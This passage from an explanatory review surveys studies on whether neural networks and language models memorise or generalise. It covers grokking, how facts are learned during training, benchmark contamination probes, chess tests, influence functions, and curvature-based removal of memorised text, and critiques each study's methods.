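Grokking needs fairly specific conditions. Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks on the thirty-digit task with different settings. With too little weight decay, a network only memorised. A moderate amount produced grokking, and a larger amount made the network learn the rule straight away. With too much, it learned nothing. On addition modulo 67, weight decay was not enough by itself, and the network generalised only when the researchers built at least one of its two tables of weights as the product of two smaller tables. They also found settings in which a network began to generalise, went back to memorising, and then generalised again.

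Some rules may be too hard for a given network. Power and colleagues' networks never learned to compute x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. They attribute grokking to how the errors on training and test data vary with the overall size of the weights.

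The size of the network matters too. Song and Ye, whose small networks learned arithmetic straight away despite having room to memorise it, tried to predict how large a network must be to grok. They used division modulo each of the ten primes from 97 to 139. They measured how long networks of each size took to learn the rule from half the table, and to memorise an equally large set of random answers.

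Larger networks both memorised the answers and learned the rule faster, but memorising time fell more steeply with size. Small networks that could learn the task found the rule before they could have memorised the answers, so generalisation was not delayed. Networks grokked once they were large enough to memorise faster than they could learn the rule. Ranking the ten primes by the network size at which the two times were equal gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began. Grokking typically began in networks about 32 per cent smaller than those in which the two times were equal.

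A larger prime means a larger table, which takes longer to memorise. Song and Ye extrapolated from their results that above a prime of about 168, no network of any size would grok in all ten repeated runs. Some sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199, so the trend held, but the boundary was higher than predicted. The method also has to be recalibrated for each kind of training, and the results for deeper networks were inconclusive. Another weakness is that the network may also be memorising during the time they measure for learning the rule.

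### Do language models grok?

The toy networks see the same few thousand examples thousands of times, while a large language model sees much of its training text only once, and that text contains far more information than the model can store. If Song and Ye's results extend to large language models, which is a very long extrapolation, a model should often learn a common rule before it could memorise the examples.

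Varma and colleagues give another reason for caution. Arithmetic tasks produce a sharp jump because the network has one efficient solution that is slow to learn and one inefficient solution that is fast to learn, with nothing in between. Language involves many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and their circuits probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Even if each skill involved some delay, the model as a whole would probably improve gradually.

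Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delays between memorisation and generalisation in separate parts of the training data. They examined ten versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's average penalty on it fell to a low level and stayed there. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each version to follow instructions and then tested it on mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry.

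Li and colleagues found no single moment at which the model began to generalise. Different groups of texts reached a low penalty at different times, and scores on related test questions improved later. The delay was longer for groups the model had taken longer to learn. They call this local grokking.

Each layer of OLMoE contains many small networks called experts, and the model uses only some of them for a given text. The researchers also studied each text's route, meaning which experts the model used for it. After the penalty on a group of texts had levelled off, their routes continued to become more alike. The researchers interpret this as a change from handling each text separately to using shared methods. The similarity of the routes correlated very strongly with test scores (above 0.92 in absolute value in all four subjects), but these correlations rest on at most ten points in a single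 training run, and any two quantities that change steadily during training would correlate strongly.

The main weakness is the definition of memorisation. A low penalty may only mean that a text is predictable, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can level off before the model has reached some of the texts. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and this grouping alone makes each group's scores rise steeply at that point. The results show that abilities can continue to improve after the penalty on some texts has stopped falling, but they are much weaker evidence that the model first stored those texts and later replaced them with a rule.

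In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the further training makes it unclear which effects come from the original training, and that Li and colleagues have no separate set of unseen cases. Muckatira and colleagues test whether small models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differs in a single feature, such as the form of a verb. They separate test items whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase did not.

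For five of the six grammatical patterns that met the conditions for the test, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the seen phrases before the unseen ones. Random divisions of the items into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such a long gap. This comparison shows that the two groups differ, but not that exposure to the exact phrase is the reason. Phrases that appear in ordinary text probably also contain more common words, which a model learns earlier. Whatever its cause, the gap narrows with further training.

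A broader study, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), tracked the order in which models acquire skills by giving 91 simple tasks to saved versions of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying came first, followed by many simple operations on words and finding facts in a passage, then logic and simple knowledge of the world, and finally arithmetic in several steps. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but only when the researchers used a fixed level of accuracy to decide when a model had acquired a skill. Combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", mostly came after their parts. This suggests that models build on skills they already have, but the study does not separate rules from stored examples, since a model that turns "run" into "running" may have seen that pair many times.

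### How facts arrive during training

When a model learns facts, it can learn the general pattern before the particular items, the reverse of grokking. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, similar to those that Allen-Zhu and Li used to measure capacity. The test biographies described each person in wordings that the model had not seen used for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a sentence.

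The model learned in three phases. First, it quickly learned how common each answer was overall, such as how many people worked for each company. Its performance then plateaued for a long time, at exactly the score expected of a model that knew these frequencies but nothing about individuals. Finally, it began to learn which facts belonged to whom. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

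As in Nanda and colleagues' network, important changes took place inside the model while its score stayed level. The model can use a stored fact only if attention carries information from the person's name to the place where it predicts the answer. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed through the level period, the new model learned facts without the delay.

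The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the training data more often than others, because the model could develop the necessary attention patterns from the frequent ones. But it then took longer to learn about the rare ones. Training on a small group first and then on everyone avoided much of this problem, and the model learned more in the same time.

As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. Before that, its predictions for those people had reflected how common each answer was. It was less confident about them than about people who were in the training data, so its probabilities still contained some information about whether it had learned a fact.

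New facts could also displace old ones. When the researchers continued training on new people only, the model forgot much of what it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the layers that store associations between names and facts. Full-sized language models train on far more varied text than these template biographies, and the study does not show how much they would forget.

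## Is a model's success on a task recall or reasoning?

With small arithmetic networks, researchers know which rule to look for. When a large model passes a law exam or repairs a program, they usually know neither the method it used nor everything in its training data. The model may have recalled a stored answer or reasoned, which here means working out an answer it had not stored. To distinguish the two, researchers mostly change something about the task, such as its wording, and check whether the model still succeeds. Other tests involve examining the training text or altering the model itself.

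### Exam questions with a part missing

MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has been online with its answers for years. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. For 13.8 per cent, the results contained both much of the question's wording and the right answer.

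A question can be online without a model having memorised it, so they also tested six models with two kinds of fill-in-the-blank probe. In the first, they hid a wrong option, told the model which answer was right, and asked it to write the missing text. Even someone who knows the subject should have no way of knowing how the examiner worded a wrong option. In the second, they hid the longest content word in the question. The table shows each model's success rate in per cent.

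| Model | Hidden option, exact | Hidden option, at least half the words | Hidden word, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 37.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9 | 43.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 21.4 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 76.6 | 0.0 |

Reddy and Karmakar count a question as memorised if the model restored the word or at least half of the option. On average, 72.5 per cent of the questions met this standard, and they conclude that the models had memorised the vast majority.

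This conclusion is too strong. The study puts the chance of guessing the hidden word at about 0.002 per cent by treating every word in the language as equally likely, but the rest of a sentence often narrows the choice to a few. Wrong options also tend to resemble the other options, so half the words may be easy to guess. Exact restoration is better evidence, and the five models other than DeepSeek-R1 achieved it for about 17 per cent of questions. Even then, a model that sees "both", "only the first" and "only the second" can easily supply "neither". The study also lacks results from the same probe on questions written after the models' training, the kind of comparison that Cooper and colleagues made for passages from books.

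DeepSeek-R1 never restored an option or a word exactly, but it produced half of the option's words more often than any other model. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that it had stored the ideas in the questions without their wording. A scoring fault seems more likely. R1 writes out its thinking before it answers, and a program that scored this text along with the answer would find many of the right words but never an exact match. In this study, R1 also got only 29 per cent of ordinary questions right, when guessing would give 25 per cent.

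In a further experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 56.4 per cent, and to 54.5 per cent when the new version described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on the reworded questions. A breakdown of the same answers by subject gives an accuracy of 66 per cent on the original questions instead of 61.5, so at least one set of figures must be wrong, and the size of the fall is uncertain.

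### From known chess positions to random boards

Chess lets researchers vary how familiar a problem is to a model without seeing its training data. Some opening positions appear in thousands of published games, but there are about 10⁴³ possible positions, so most have never occurred. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compares three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains well-known positions, each of which occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second set, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and kept the position if it was not in the database. For the third, the program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

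Each model received the position as text and had to name the best move. A chess engine then calculated the loss in hundredths of a pawn, meaning how much worse the move left the player's position. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table shows the results for two models at their lowest thinking settings.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves (%) | Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, average loss |
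|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.2 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| After random moves | 8.2 | 207.2 | 17.0 | 434.1 |
| Random boards | 51.6 | 728.6 | 72.0 | 829.7 |

The illegal moves are the more convincing result. A bishop moves the same way on every board, so a model that had fully learned the rules should not break them more often in strange positions. However, some of these errors were only in notation, because the program also counted unreadable moves as illegal, including 14.4 per cent of Claude's answers.

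Loss is harder to interpret, because the sets may differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained only on games against itself, had an average loss between 4 and 54 depending on the set. To allow for this, Pleiss and colleagues left out illegal moves and compared each model's loss with that of random legal moves on the same boards. GPT-5 with minimal thinking did about four times better than random play in well-known positions, but no better on random boards.

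With more thinking, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 850 to 299 on random boards and from about 51 to 12 in well-known positions. Pleiss and colleagues argue that thinking mainly amplifies memorisation, since on random boards it reduced the loss by a smaller proportion and needed about five times as many tokens. This reading seems strange, because recalled positions can't explain a reduction of nearly two-thirds on boards that almost certainly never occurred in any game. The result fits a model that can apply the rules step by step, though slowly and unreliably. All these models are now old, and the study tested neither Gemini nor Claude with more thinking.

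### Reworded tasks and renamed variables

When GPT-4o had to continue a memorised Shakespeare poem, its performance collapsed after small changes to the text, but on a recent BBC article it declined gradually. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) base a test of models that write and analyse code on this contrast. They gave eight open models tasks from 19 public tests and altered each task in five steps. They reworded English task descriptions more and more heavily. In tasks that start from existing code, they gave random new names to more and more of the variables, which doesn't change what the program does.

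They scored the answers at each step and took the largest drop between one step and the next:

sensitivity = largest value of (score at step k − score at step k + 1)

A high sensitivity might mean that the model had memorised the original task. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8, far above the other models. Most models stayed below 0.4 on code-writing tasks. All of them were more sensitive when they had to write tests for existing programs, at around 0.4 to 0.7.

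Researchers had long suspected that two of the test sets, Defects4J and CVEFixes, were in many models' training data. Yet sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on the first and below 0.1 on the second. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had generalised, but they also offer another explanation. A model that has seen many slightly different copies of a program may have learned to tolerate small changes to it without being able to solve new problems. In that case, the most heavily memorised tasks would have the lowest sensitivity and so appear the least memorised. Sensitivity also measures only how much a model's results change between versions of a task, so a model that fails every version scores zero.

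Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high value is also ambiguous. The model may have memorised the original, or it may have learned the method so imperfectly that a small change makes it fail. Separating these explanations requires questions whose original version no model could have memorised.

### Easy questions asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides such questions, although it was designed to measure reliability. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, that most people can answer in about a minute. Some are text puzzles, and others ask about an image, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote new questions and keep about 80 per cent of them private.

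Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the probability that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

(number of ways to pick 4 from c) / (number of ways to pick 4 from 6)

With five right answers, this is 5/15, or one third. A group's score is the product of this figure for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers the score from 1 to one third. The table gives the results for the best five models, in per cent.

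| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |

The average in the last column is about 86 per cent. Some fall is inevitable when all 16 tries must be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly over all questions, it would get all 16 right only about 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because its errors fell mostly on a few questions, which it repeatedly got wrong.

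When one of the twelve best models made any errors in a group, it usually made them on only one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same question, but few failed the other three questions. In a public test with one famous original, this pattern could easily have been mistaken for memorisation. Here there was no famous original, and the models did about equally well on the first question written for a group and on its variants. So a model can succeed on one version of a problem and fail on another simply because its ability is fragile.

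The causes of the errors support the same conclusion. An AI judge attributed 73 per cent of the wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects that partly overlap. In about 8 per cent, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, such as the original form of a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. Some of these errors do look like recall interfering with reading.

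The scores do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 90.8 per cent of the original questions right on one try. Nobody measured how they would do over sixteen tries.

### Tracing answers back to the training text

If a model recalls an answer, its success should depend on how often that answer appears in its training text. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested this with Pythia, whose training data anyone can search. They took pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often they occurred in the same document. This gives an estimate based on counting alone:

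P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count of the two together / count of the question phrase

They then ranked the phrase pairs twice, once by this estimate and once by the probability Pythia gave to the answer phrase. If the rankings agree, Pythia's predictions follow the counts.

The agreement was closest for trivia questions, with a rank correlation above 0.35, and it grew with model size. It was weaker for the MMLU questions that require reasoning. The researchers found no significant correlation for translation or school mathematics problems, and they conclude that the models rely more on generalisation on these tasks.

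This is good evidence for trivia but very weak evidence for mathematics, because Pythia solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems, which left almost no successful reasoning to explain. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of following the counts, so a model that answered at random would also seem to generalise.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing types of mathematical question that their models got right at least 80 per cent of the time. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as "(7 − 4) × 7" or finding the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to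 each answer, using influence functions:

influence ≈ −∇log p(answer) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

L is the model's penalty on the document, and ∇ (the gradient) measures how a quantity changes with each parameter. H describes how the gradient of the overall training penalty changes with the parameters. The product −H⁻¹∇L(document) estimates how the parameters would have shifted if the document had counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇log p(answer) gives the effect of that shift on the log-probability of the answer. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so the researchers used an approximation.

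They looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, these documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. However, the full sample of 5 million documents did contain mathematical answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps of the solution in less influential documents.

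The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. One contained a short JavaScript function that computes the slope from any two points. Documents that gave the method for slopes, in code or as a formula, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. The same documents tended to influence answers to many questions of the same type, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap, as one would expect if each fact came from its own sources.

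Part of the overlap came from the format of the worked solutions, but questions that looked similar and required no calculation mostly did not show this overlap. A larger uncertainty is that 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data. The sample might have missed rare documents that state the answer to a sum and have the most influence on it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for simple arithmetic, and the slope documents support their view. The study covers only a few kinds of elementary mathematics and leaves out the influence of post-training.

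### Removing the weights that recite text

Another approach is to impair a model's ability to recite memorised text and see which other abilities get worse. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2. The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss, its penalty for wrong predictions, rises when its weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, curvature is high in some directions because a small change there can ruin the recitation. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so a direction that matters to only one has low curvature when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that matter to many texts still have high curvature on average. Removing the low-curvature directions should therefore remove recitation and spare more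 general abilities.

To find these directions, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. A weight matrix W turns a list of incoming numbers, a, into a list of outgoing ones. For each token they recorded a and also g, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the outgoing numbers. Averages of products of these numbers give two tables, A for the inputs and G for the gradients. Each table has a set of main directions (its eigenvectors), v for A and u for G, and a strength for each direction, μ for A and λ for G. One can then write the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

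W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The curvature of each part is approximately λᵢμⱼ. In three of the later layers, the researchers kept the parts with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The edit reduced the share of memorised training passages the model could recite from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent, and the share of famous historical quotations from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The next table shows how much of its original score the model kept on each kind of task.

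| Task | Score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

Accuracy on factual questions fell when the model had to recall the facts, but hardly changed when it could read them. The drop was largest for rare kinds of fact, such as who runs which company, where accuracy fell by 78 per cent. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as the largest city in a country, changed little. This fits the idea that the flat directions hold information that is useful for few texts.

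The damage to mathematics is more surprising. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model set out every step as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or calculates with weights that few other tasks use. The damage is consistent with either explanation, since small networks that add by an exact rule also use a specialised mechanism for it.

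The top and bottom of the table are not strictly comparable, because a recitation with a single wrong token counts as a failure. But the edit caused more than occasional slips, since the success rate on the training passages was still only 8.8 per cent when the researchers accepted recitations with up to a quarter of the tokens wrong. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so its effect was not limited to memorised passages.

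Memorised text would be easier to remove if training stored it separately. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a way to do this. The method reserves some of the network's neurons for memorisation, and each training text switches on its own fixed selection of them. When a text is repeated, the same neurons switch on each time and can absorb its particular wording, which leaves the shared neurons for what texts have in common. In tests on small models of various sizes, trained on simple stories, the method isolated memorised text. It worked less well when half of the repetitions carried the wrong label and so switched on different neurons. That could be a problem on the web, where the same passage appears in many slightly different copies.

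### Proofs of open problems

An unsolved problem offers a direct test, because the training data cannot contain the solution. The news site The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Among later results, Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof, from November 2026, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

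The model is very unlikely to have recalled the whole disproof from a forgotten paper, since mathematicians had worked on the problem for 80 years. It probably wasn't following the general opinion in its training text either, because people usually conjecture what they expect to be true, so that opinion probably favoured the conjecture. Before these results, Merullo and colleagues had already written that models' successes on new problems near the limits of human ability are strong evidence against explaining everything they do by memorisation.

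A new proof may still depend heavily on recall. Mathematicians build proofs from known theorems and techniques, and a model that has stored very many of them could have an advantage in finding a combination that nobody has tried. Success on an open problem shows that the model did more than retrieve the answer, but not how much of the work was retrieval. It is also weak evidence of how the same model answers a trivia question or an exam question it has seen before.

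On simple reading tasks, some recent models still fall back on memory. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures, and asked three models to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text. However, when the text contradicted what the models had learned about the public figure, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of them ever gave the public figure's details. This differs markedly from BERT, which often ignored altered facts in its input.

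But when the text did not mention the person's occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often for someone with the celebrity's name than for someone with an invented name. The difference was 15 points for age and 7 for country. Promising a bonus for every specific answer made the problem worse, while a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name removed it. Checking the labels against an encyclopedia would not have exposed the error, because 98.6 per cent of the unsupported answers were true of the celebrity.
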